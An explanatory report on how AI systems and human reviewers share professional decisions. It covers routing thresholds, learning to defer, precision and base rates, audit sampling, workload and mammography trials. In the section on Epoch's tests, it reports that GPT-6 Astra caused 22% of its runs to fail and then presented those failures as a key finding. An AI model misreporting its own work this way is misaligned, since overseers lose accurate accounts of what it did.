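# Human Review of AI-Prepared Professional Decisions: Explanations, Uncertainty Signals, Authority and Workload

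## How an AI system and a human reviewer share a decision

Many courts, hospitals and public agencies now have an AI system read a case file and propose an outcome (its recommendation) before a professional makes the final decision. Increasingly, the system also writes out its reasons. The professional, or reviewer, may be a caseworker, a judge or a radiologist, and can accept, change or reject the recommendation. For some kinds of case, the organisation does not use a reviewer.

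Organizations usually share decisions with an AI system because they are short of staff time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied the judgments that a court grants to a creditor when the debtor never answers the claim. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year in debt-collection cases, and they have about four minutes for a file that averages 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that a major defect should have prevented the judgment in 4% of the cases and that the court should have awarded less in 10%.

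An AI system's help with reading is useful to reviewers with little time, but it makes it less clear who decides. Formal authority is the right to make a decision, while effective authority is actual influence over the outcome. A reviewer who has four minutes to decide and a recommendation already on the screen has full formal authority but may exercise very little effective authority.

### One application, from intake to record

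A fictional benefits office receives 1,000 applications a week. Of these, 100 should not be paid as submitted because of a problem such as income above the limit or a missing document. A reviewer needs ten minutes to check one application properly, so the office spends about 167 hours a week on review. One applicant this week has lost his job and has uploaded payslips, a bank statement and a letter from his old employer.

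Intake turns that pile into text that software can search. The Default Assistant, which Worledge and colleagues built with the Los Angeles court, shows how the assessment can then proceed. For each legal requirement, the program retrieves the pages most likely to matter, and a language model copies out the quotations and tables it needs. The program then looks for each passage in the original filing and discards any it cannot find. The model writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", only after this check, with an explanation that points to the remaining passages. For the man's application, a similar program would give a separate answer on each condition of the benefit, next to the line of the payslip or letter that supports it.

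Routing is the rule that sends a case either to automatic handling or to a reviewer. A simple rule uses the AI system's own confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried one at Google DeepMind on a different task, checking whether sentences written by a chatbot were true. They ran their model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. Where that share was 62% or lower, people decided by majority vote. The rule sent people 280 of the 1,918 sentences, and they were right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the model. This added about 30 correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The improvement was small, and it depended on the model's confidence being low where people were more accurate than it was. Reviewers cannot correct a case they never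 see, so *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, ties human oversight partly to which outputs reach reviewers, as well as to the reviewers' competence.

If the man's application does go to a reviewer, she opens a packet containing the file, the recommendation, the reasons and sometimes an uncertainty signal, meaning anything that indicates how likely the AI system is to be wrong in this case, such as a percentage, a colour or a cautious phrase. The Los Angeles screen shows the recommendation, a short explanation and the quoted lines, and lets the reviewer open the page they come from, but it has no uncertainty signal. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes a fuller packet for benefits decisions. A language model extracts the facts, and a Bayesian network (a diagram of conditions linked by probabilities) combines them, so that a reader can see which statutory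 conditions the system assessed, on what evidence and with what probability. The worked example uses a hypothetical applicant file, so it illustrates the design but doesn't show that it works. Somebody also has to choose which conditions go into the diagram, and the paper rightly treats that choice as a question of legislative authority.

The reviewer now decides. If she departs from the recommendation, her decision is called an override. The record needs to include at least her decision, the recommendation and reasons as she saw them, and any change she made. An auditor who later sees only an outcome and a signature cannot tell whether she read the payslips or clicked through without reading them.

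### Three ways to divide the work

In one arrangement, the AI system settles some cases alone. DERM analyses photographs of skin lesions for the English health service. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, it can release people with harmless-looking lesions from the urgent cancer pathway, while a dermatologist reviews every lesion it labels pre-cancer or cancer. NHS England expects that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases this way. Nobody signs off those cases individually, so people exercise judgement over them only by setting the rule for which cases need review. That rule can include exceptions. For example, NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service, requires a professional's review for people with black or brown skin to reduce the risk of missed cancers, in its guidance *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing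 and triaging skin lesions*.

In another arrangement, the AI system replaces one of two human readers. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a Swedish study in which one radiologist plus AI detected 261 cancers, while two radiologists detected 250. When the radiologist and the software disagree, people usually arbitrate. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which followed 50,000 women, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. They dismissed false alarms from the AI tool, but they also overruled it on some cancers that were found later, between screenings or at the next round.

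In the remaining arrangement, the AI system advises on every case and a person decides each one. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in early 2026 that the state's employment agency planned to handle unemployment appeals this way. Its tool would draft a ruling from the hearing record, and a referee would have to approve it. The Default Assistant has the same design, but its testers so far have been 66 law students, not court staff.

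*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) sorts 13 screening studies into nearly the same groups, but its material shows that the boundaries between them are not sharp. In the Swedish trial MASAI, the software's risk score decided whether one or two radiologists read an examination, so a radiologist still read every routine case. Arrangements also change over time. Utah lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions, and the plan is for doctors to check only a sample of cases. Seven months in, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors were still reviewing renewals and that the sample, set at 10%, would begin in the second phase.

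### Counting the errors

Suppose the benefits office buys a system that flags applications it takes to be defective, and that a week's results look like this.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The 90 sound applications with a flag are false positives, and those applicants may wait for money that the office owes them. The ten defective applications that passed are false negatives. Sensitivity, which computer scientists often call recall, is the share of defective applications that the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of sound applications that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, which is also 90%. Precision is the share of flagged applications that are defective, here 90 of 180, or half.

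So a system that is "90% accurate" by every ordinary reckoning produces flags that are wrong every second time. The reason is the base rate, the share of applications that are defective to begin with. Sound applications outnumber defective ones nine to one, and a small error rate on a large group yields as many flags as a high success rate on a small one. In symbols, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *b*:

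precision = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*))

If the base rate of defective applications falls from 10% to 1% and the system does not change, then out of 1,000 applications it catches nine of the ten defective ones and flags 99 sound ones. Precision drops to about 8%. Overall accuracy stays at 90%, although a program that passed every application would be 99% accurate.

Real studies show the same pattern. The Los Angeles study required the creditor to prove the chain of ownership of the debt, and only 6 of 204 evaluations involved a defect in that proof. Unassisted law students were right 88% of the time, but the precision of their rejections was 12%, with three of roughly 25 correct. With the Default Assistant, accuracy rose to 93% and precision to 21%, but the students still missed half of the defects. In German mammography screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer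 detection in population-based mammography screening* reports 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and a precision of 17.9% for recalls, so about five of every six women called back did not have cancer. Screening programmes accept this because missing a cancer is so much worse than calling a woman back for a second appointment. An office whose false flags lead it to withhold rent money may weigh the two errors differently.

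Raising sensitivity usually lowers specificity, because a system that flags more cases catches more real ones but also raises more false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography system with the first human reader over 39 months of follow-up. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, versus 43.7% and 95.2% for the reader. A single success rate doesn't separate the two kinds of error. For example, Nevada's contract for its appeals tool requires nine of ten decisions to be correct in the judgment of state workers, but doesn't distinguish between wrongly denying benefits and wrongly granting them.

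### From control rooms to written reasons

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before benefits claims were automated. Bainbridge (1983), writing about chemical plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers who distrust the human operator automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is monitoring, which people do badly when almost nothing goes wrong. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Automating the easy parts of a job can also make the hard parts harder, because the operator comes to them with less practice and less sense of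 the plant's current state.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could help. False alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the alarm without considering the base rate. A caseworker who finds one real defect in every twelve flags has good reason to stop opening them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each problem. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused automation when they did not intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers outright.

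Researchers call this uncritical deference to software "automation bias", which Worledge and colleagues define as the tendency to rely blindly on AI recommendations. They argue that it does the most damage when a reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation on a question she would have got right alone. Their participants did this in a few cases on most requirements, although they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

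Decision algorithms then brought the problem into public administration. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists court cases and inquiries over benefits systems, including Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch system SyRI and Michigan's MiDAS, which looked for unemployment fraud. The journalist Suzanne Blake recounts in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan later reviewed 22,000 of the MiDAS fraud findings and that 93% did not involve fraud, a precision of 7%. The state now uses an AI tool called MiCARA to look for errors in food-benefit cases before approval, and says that an eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. It has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly, so outsiders cannot calculate the tool's precision.

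Older systems typically gave the reviewer a score or a code, but a language model can produce paragraphs that resemble a colleague's memo. Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 recent works on decision support in *AI as Teammate or Tool* and concluded that textual and conversational explanations often raise trust without reliably improving judgement.

Agencies that adopt these systems promise to reduce reviewers' work and reserve human judgement for complex or high-impact cases. Utah's officials hope to lighten clinicians' workload by handing routine prescription renewals to AI. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the employment agency's entry for an award, put the reduction in decision time at up to 75%, though the tool had not yet gone live, and said that referees keep complete decision-making authority. By early 2026, officials were telling The Nevada Independent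 that the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, followed by 10 to 30 minutes of human review, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without AI. On those figures, long appeals would take much less time, but the simplest would take longer than before.

If the benefits office fully reviewed only the 180 flagged applications, its weekly review load would fall from 10,000 minutes to 1,800, but ten defective applications would go through unseen. Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt two assumptions behind these figures: that a flagged application takes no longer to check than an average one, and that the reviewer still judges it independently.

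## Deciding which cases need a person

The benefits office saves time only on applications that no reviewer checks in full, so it needs a rule for picking them. Agencies usually promise to automate the "routine" ones. "Routine" can mean that the AI system's confidence is high, that the case resembles many earlier ones, or that little is at stake. These properties often occur together, but a rule based on only one of them goes wrong when the others are missing.

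Suppose the last payslip of the man who lost his job includes severance pay, which lifts that month's income above the limit. The AI system treats it as regular pay and recommends a refusal with 98% confidence. The case also looks typical, because layoffs are common. An office that closes every case above 95% confidence without review would refuse him, and no reviewer would see the mistake.

Another applicant is claiming reimbursement for one bus ticket and has sent a handwritten receipt in a language the system rarely processes. The system's confidence in its recommendation is 60%. The recommendation may well be wrong, but ten minutes of a reviewer's time would cost more than the ticket.

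A family applies for emergency rent help three days before an eviction. The papers are complete, the office has handled hundreds of similar applications, and the system recommends refusal with 99% confidence. If this is the one case in a hundred that the system gets wrong, correcting the mistake with a payment next month will not get the family's flat back.

### Chow's rule and fallible reviewers

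The standard formula for this choice goes back to C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s on when a character-recognition machine should decline to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in its modern form. If *c* is the loss from declining a case, as a fraction of the loss from an error, the machine should decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − *c* or lower. For example, if passing a case to a person is a tenth as bad as a mistake, the machine should keep only the cases where that probability is above 90%.

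That version has no separate term for the person's own mistakes. To add one, let *p* be the AI system's confidence, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, *r* the cost of a review and *h* the share of cases in which the reviewer errs. The office can measure all the costs in minutes of staff time, so that *r* is 10 and an *L* of 1,000 means a mistake as bad as wasting 1,000 minutes. If the office lets the recommendation stand, it expects to lose (1 − *p*)*L*. If it sends the case to a reviewer, it pays *r* for certain and expects to lose *hL* as well. Automation is therefore cheaper when

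(1 − *p*)*L* < *r* + *hL*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *h* − *r*/*L*.

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) derived a rule of the same form for a cheap computer model followed by an expensive one. It is best to call the expensive model only when its chance of being right exceeds the cheap model's by more than the cost of the call. With a reviewer in place of the expensive model, the gain in accuracy is (1 − *h*) − *p* and the cost is *r*/*L*.

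The table gives the confidence above which the office should automate, assuming a review takes ten minutes. The last column uses roughly the error rate of the people in Google DeepMind's fact-checking trial.

| Loss from a wrong decision | Reviewer never errs | Reviewer errs in 3% of cases | Reviewer errs in 29% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
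| 100,000 | 0.9999 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

If the reviewer never made mistakes, the threshold would approach certainty as the stakes rose. But if she errs in 3% of cases, it can never pass 0.97, because her mistakes become more harmful at the same rate as the machine's. Raising the stakes from 1,000 to 100,000 then moves the threshold by about one percentage point. The family's application, at 99%, is above the threshold at both levels.

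An office that wants people to decide its gravest cases needs reasons beyond the harm that errors cause, at least while the available review is the same ten-minute check. One reason is accountability, since somebody should be able to explain a refusal and answer for it. Another is that some decisions can't be reversed. An office that wrongly withholds a payment can pay it later and apologize, if it learns of the mistake, but no later decision can undo a family's eviction. Applicants also have a right to be heard before an official decides against them, which matters in itself even when the hearing changes nothing.

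A hearing can also make the decision more accurate. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that a human expert may know things the software doesn't, and may therefore beat even the best possible classifier. For example, an hour's interview with the applicant might reduce the reviewer's error rate from 3% to 0.5%. If an error counts as a loss of 100,000 minutes, the expected total loss, including review time, is 3,010 minutes for the ten-minute check and only 560 for the interview. The threshold rises to 0.994, so the family's application now goes to a person. If an error counts as a loss of only 1,000 minutes, the interview has the higher total, 65 minutes against 40 for the check. These figures are invented, but they show that high stakes justify a slower and better review, and do very little to justify a quick signature.

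The case of the man with the severance pay shows a different weakness. His 98% clears every threshold in the table for a reviewer who can err, and the formula handles the case correctly given that figure, but the figure is wrong. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the machine knew the true probabilities. It adds that Fumera and colleagues later found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates contain significant error, and proposed separate thresholds for different outcomes. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) goes further and calls the rule inappropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data, as office systems normally do.

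The formula doesn't include how typical a case is, but this affects whether anyone should trust *p* and *h*. The office has little reason to trust an estimate of 60% or 95% for something as unusual as the handwritten bus receipt, but it can ignore the problem there because so little depends on the answer.

Offices should also check what a reported confidence level refers to. A system that assesses each legal requirement separately may report 99% confidence for each. If a claim has ten requirements and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten findings are right is about 90%.

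### A fixed threshold or a trained router

A single threshold also assumes that reviewers are equally good at every kind of case. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that ranking cases by the first decider's confidence is optimal if the second decider's error rate is constant. It can fail if the second decider is a specialist. For example, the AI system might be right on 70% of self-employed applicants, and the reviewers on 97%. For applicants with foreign pensions, the figures might be 65% and 55%. A confidence threshold of 0.68 would then send the reviewers the foreign-pension cases, where they do worse than the AI system, and leave the AI system to decide the self-employed cases, where reviewers could help most.

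Low confidence may also mean that a person could not decide the case more accurately. If the rules leave it unclear whether two flatmates count as a couple, and past decisions went either way, the system will be unsure and a reviewer may be no more likely to match the official answer. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe this as label noise, where a confidence threshold wastefully forwards cases on which both the system and the reviewer perform at chance. A person may still owe the applicant a reasoned decision, but the office should not expect review to improve accuracy in such cases.

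Learning to defer trains the router to find the cases where people do better. The training data consist of past cases, each with the correct outcome and the reviewer's answer. The system has a classifier, which proposes an outcome, and a "rejector", which decides whether to use that proposal or send the case to the reviewer. Training counts an error when the rejector keeps a case that the classifier gets wrong or sends one that the reviewer gets wrong. The best possible rejector sends a case whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the classifier to get it right. Adding a penalty for the reviewer's time gives the rule above, with an *h* that varies from case to case.

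This error count does not change smoothly as a model is adjusted, which makes it hard to minimize directly, so researchers train on a substitute. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), added "defer" to the list of possible outcomes. Each training case raises the score of the true outcome, and also raises the score of "defer" if the reviewer was right. The trained system defers when "defer" has the highest score. They argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together because, with limited data, a classifier trained alone may struggle with a complicated group of cases that it could have left to the reviewer.

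*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), by contrast, trains the two parts separately because data are limited, and shows that they still converge on the best possible pair. Its rejector also chooses which of several experts gets each case, which is closer to how an office with a dozen caseworkers works.

The main practical obstacle is getting the data. To set a fixed threshold, the office needs a sample of cases with known outcomes, to check the confidence scores, and a rough estimate of reviewer error. Learning to defer also requires the reviewer's own answer on each training case, preferably given before she saw the recommendation. Benefits files rarely contain both her answer and an independent record of the correct answer. The outcome recorded as correct is usually the reviewer's own decision, so she appears never to make a mistake, and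 a router trained on those records would defer to her far too often. To get independent answers, the office would have to pay a second set of people to decide a sample of cases again.

Reviewers' performance also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They built a router that tracks such changes using the time and the expert's recent record. They tested it on photographs of ten kinds of object, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. For the simulated expert based on the annotator who tired most sharply, the combined system was right on 93.7% of images, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary learned router. The gains for the other two were about two percentage points and one percentage point. Replaying the annotators' real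 answers gave similar gains, though with only 200 answers per annotator, the researchers could not confirm the smallest gain.

In a second test, with chest X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue to make differences between methods visible, so the results don't show how much a hospital would gain. Nobody has yet tried the method with working clinicians. It would also require the office to keep a running record of when each employee makes mistakes, and Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use this record to monitor individual workers.

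When the cases change, both methods can fail without visible signs. If the income limit rises in January, the AI system may go on applying the old one with the same confidence as before, and a fixed threshold will let those decisions through. A learned router's estimate of what reviewers are good at may also be out of date. It learns about reviewers only from the cases it sends them, so, as Mou and colleagues observe, a system that rarely defers cannot detect when a tired expert has recovered. They suggest deferring a few extra cases to find out. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies routers that keep learning while in use, with simulated experts who come and go and whose accuracy can drift from perfect to random.

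For most offices, a fixed threshold with written exceptions seems a better starting point than a learned router. It needs less data, and a manager can read it to see why a case did or didn't go to a person. A learned router makes more sense where routine work already provides an independent check, as when a biopsy confirms or corrects the reading of a scan.

### Auditing the cases that nobody sees

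Suppose the benefits office puts the loss from a wrong decision at 1,000 minutes and automates decisions with confidence above 0.96. Of the week's 1,000 applications, 600 exceed that threshold, with an average confidence of 0.99. If the confidence is calibrated, so that 99% of the cases marked 99% are right, the office should expect 600 × 0.01 = 6 errors. Reviewers who err in 3% of cases would make about 18 errors on the same applications.

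But the figure of six comes entirely from the system's own confidence. If the system is right on only 95% of these cases, the office makes 30 errors a week and its statistics look the same. Complaints will not reliably reveal the difference, because people who receive too much money seldom write in, and some people whom the office wrongly refuses will assume it was right. Reviewers may override many recommendations on the other 400 applications, but this does not help much either, because the system was less sure of those cases.

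The office therefore has to reopen a random sample of the closed cases. If it checked only the lowest-confidence cases, it would never reach the man with the severance pay. A 10% sample, the share that Utah plans for prescription renewals, would be 60 applications and ten hours of work a week. At the promised error rate, auditors would find about three errors in five weeks. At the worse rate, they would find about 15, and a week without any would be unusual. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1%, the office would need about 300 files in a row without an error.

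That calculation holds only if the auditors make no mistakes. If they also err in 3% of cases, they will make about nine mistakes in 300 files, three times the number of errors they are looking for. A second person has to settle each disagreement between auditor and machine, and the auditors should reach their own answer before they see the recommendation. An audit done this way also gives the office some of the independent answers it would need to train a router.

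### Ruling out low-risk mammograms

Later diagnoses show which women screened for breast cancer had the disease, whereas a benefits office has no comparable records. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used 114,229 past mammograms from one American institution to simulate letting software close the low-risk cases. Of the women screened, 864 were diagnosed with cancer within a year. The AI model Mirai gave each mammogram a risk score, and the researchers varied the score below which no radiologist would look at it.

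The framework counts missed cancers in three steps. The gross figure includes every cancer in the examinations that the software rules out. The net figure leaves out those that the radiologists had also missed at the time, since automation did not cause those misses. The adjusted figure subtracts extra cancers that radiologists might find in the remaining examinations because they would have fewer to read and a larger share would show disease.

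| | Cut-off 0.20 | Cut-off 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations ruled out | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Cancers among them | 223 | 49 |
| Of these, found by radiologists at the time | 141 | 30 |
| Extra missed cancers, if radiologists catch 30% of those they now miss in the rest | 121 | 0 |

The higher cut-off maximises Youden's J, a common statistic that adds sensitivity to specificity and so gives a point of each the same weight. Of the examinations it rules out, 99.7% are free of cancer, but the other 0.3% contain a quarter of all the cancers in the study. Closing these examinations would also have spared 5,803 healthy women a recall. Youden's J does not show whether that benefit is worth 121 missed cancers.

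The more cautious result depends heavily on the 30%, which Bernstein and colleagues chose as an illustration. At the lower cut-off, radiologists had missed 129 cancers in the examinations they would still read. They would need to catch about 23% of those to make up for the 30 that automation would miss. If they caught only 10%, the 36% reduction would come with about 17 extra missed cancers. Nobody knows the real figure, and the researchers say measuring it would take a study of radiologists reading with and without the software.

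Even so, this is a more useful way to set a threshold than asking managers to invent a value for *L*. Bernstein and colleagues object to earlier work based on expected utility because the relative values of different outcomes are hard to define and defend. With their method, a hospital can see how many more cancers it would miss than it does now, but it still has to debate and decide whether that number is acceptable. It also needs reliable data on outcomes, which in this study came from a single site with a year of follow-up.

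Thresholds set on one group of images can also work less well on another. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar scheme on 6,904 photographs of the eye, using software from VUNO, which employs some of the team. The software's thresholds had been set on separate images to catch 99% of disease. For diabetic retinopathy, doctors would have had to read only 7% to 8% of the images, but average sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4%. This 3.3-point loss means that the software missed at least 3.3% of the diseased eyes, more than the 1% its target allowed. Sensitivity fell by 1.2 points for macular degeneration and did not change for blocked retinal veins.

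Doctors had to read 28% to 30% of the images when an image could be closed only if it was clear of all three diseases. Similarly, the office can close a benefits claim only if every requirement is safe to leave to the machine, so the share of claims it can automate may be much smaller than the share for any one requirement.

### What an office can hand over now

Current models' high scores on many benchmarks are a poor guide to which work an office can stop checking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do themselves. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models also ranked their own output above better human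 work, which is a reason not to rely on a model alone to determine whether its decision needs review.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the previous round, explains that the score is the share of checklist items that the output satisfies. These percentages are therefore not values of *p*. When an output scores 65%, somebody has to find and fix the items it failed, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it.

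The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch's work is research and design, so the results apply only loosely to benefits claims. They suggest giving a model the narrower parts of a claim, such as copying out dates and amounts and comparing them with a limit, before trusting it to decide what an unusual payment means.

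Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. That success rate is good enough for charts because the person who asked for one can immediately see whether it is acceptable. An applicant who receives a refusal letter, by contrast, may have no idea that the office misread his payslip.

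## How much work AI saves and where the rest goes

With its threshold at 0.96, the benefits office lets the AI system close 600 of the week's 1,000 applications and sends the other 400 to reviewers. A vendor could truthfully advertise 60% fewer cases, but the reviewers will save less than 60% of their time because the applications the AI closes are mostly the quick ones.

### Counting the minutes

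Before the office bought the system, reviewers spent 10,000 minutes a week on 1,000 applications. If the 400 harder applications have always taken 15 minutes each, or 6,000 in total, the 600 easier ones took the remaining 4,000 minutes, a little under seven minutes each. The office now saves those 4,000 minutes but spends 200 of them reopening 30 of the closed applications for audit.

| | Cases | Minutes per case | Minutes a week |
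|---|---|---|---|
| Before: reviewers check everything | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| After: reviewers check the harder cases | 400 | 15 | 6,000 |
| After: auditors reopen closed cases | 30 | 6.7 | 200 |
| Total after | | | 6,200 |

Reviewing 60% fewer cases therefore saves 38% of the time. Thirty files a week is also a small audit sample. The office would need ten weeks to audit 300 files, and would have to find no errors in them, to be confident that the error rate is below 1%. A 10% audit would take 400 minutes, less than the 600 minutes implied by the overall average of ten minutes per file, and would reduce the saving to 36%.

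Arbitration can take more time than audit. If reviewers want to override the recommendation in 40 of the 400 cases, and the office requires a supervisor to spend 20 minutes on each, arbitration adds 800 minutes and cuts the saving to 30%. Even without arbitration, the saving would disappear if the AI system's output added nine and a half minutes to each of the 400 reviews.

A full account of workload therefore includes the number of cases, the minutes each one takes, the time spent on arbitration and audit, and the mental effort involved. Researchers usually measure mental effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. Each rating runs from 0 to 100, and a high performance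 rating means the person thinks they did badly. In the original version, people also compare the six items in pairs, and their choices of which mattered more determine the weights. Many researchers skip that step and take the plain average. A reviewer who gives 70 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 60 for time pressure, 40 for performance, 65 for effort and 55 for frustration has an unweighted score of 50.

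Routing can raise this score even as hours fall. Six in ten of the applications the office's reviewers handled used to be easy. Now the reviewers work a shorter week but handle only hard applications.

### Fewer readings in the MASAI trial

Breast-screening programmes also record who read each mammogram, so researchers can measure workload there better than in most offices. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, is the best test so far of whether AI can safely reduce this work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists.

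In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Sossavi and colleagues report that one radiologist read examinations scored 9 or lower, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, but radiologists saw the marks only for scores of 8 and above. Radiologists recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless the software had raised an obvious false alarm.

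AI support reduced the number of screen readings by 44%, from two per examination to roughly 1.12, according to Lund University's announcement of the results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists' time probably fell by less, because most of the eliminated readings were second looks at low-risk images, which tend to be fast.

The main safety question was whether dropping those second looks would lead to more missed cancers. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to call AI-supported screening non-inferior if the data ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than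 20% above the standard one. The upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, is just within that limit.

Lund University announced 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening, 82 compared with 93. The counts are correct, but the trial did not establish that such screening prevents one interval cancer in eight, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial does show that a programme can drop almost half of its readings without making interval cancers much more common, which is the more useful finding for a service short of radiologists.

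Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both. The sensitivity figure also needs careful interpretation, because it rises when radiologists find more cancers, even if interval cancers do not fall, and radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing and would never have harmed the woman, although sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules.

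In the MASAI trial, the software decided how many people would read each examination and also marked where they should look, so the results cannot be used to separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks. An office that copied only the routing could not assume it would get the same accuracy.

### Reading times in Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM, the German study reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, recorded how long some of its readings took. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. The study was observational, because the 119 radiologists chose whether to open each examination in a viewer with AI support. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used that viewer, which put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

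The viewer attached a "normal" tag to the 57% of examinations that the AI model rated as highly unsuspicious. If a radiologist judged an examination clear but the model rated it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

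In the AI group, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with a "normal" tag, 30 seconds for those without a tag or an alert, and 99 seconds for safety-net examinations. The mean was 39 seconds with the "normal" tag and 67 seconds without it. Both means come from readings with AI support, because the researchers could not measure times in the control group, and radiologists may well read an obviously healthy mammogram quickly whether or not it has a tag. Sossavi and colleagues are therefore mistaken to cite the difference between the means as evidence that AI can speed up reading, and they also wrongly describe it as a 43% fall in median reading time.

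The radiologists' freedom to choose their viewer also biased the comparison. They could see the tags in their worklist before choosing, and some read all the "normal" examinations with AI support and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images of an examination at once for part of the study, and because consensus meetings went more smoothly when everybody had used the same software. As a result, the control group contained more of the suspicious cases. The researchers dropped their original analysis and gave most weight to examinations that had a similar chance of ending up in either group. After this correction, radiologists in the AI group found 17.6% more cancers, and the number of consensus meetings hardly differed, at 112.7 per 1,000 women compared with 111.1.

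In the study, two people still read every mammogram and held consensus meetings about as often as before. The large saving comes from a simulation in which nobody reads the "normal" examinations. This would remove 56.7% of the readings and 19.4% of the consensus meetings. Recalls would be 15% lower than in the control group, and cancer detection would still be 16.7% higher.

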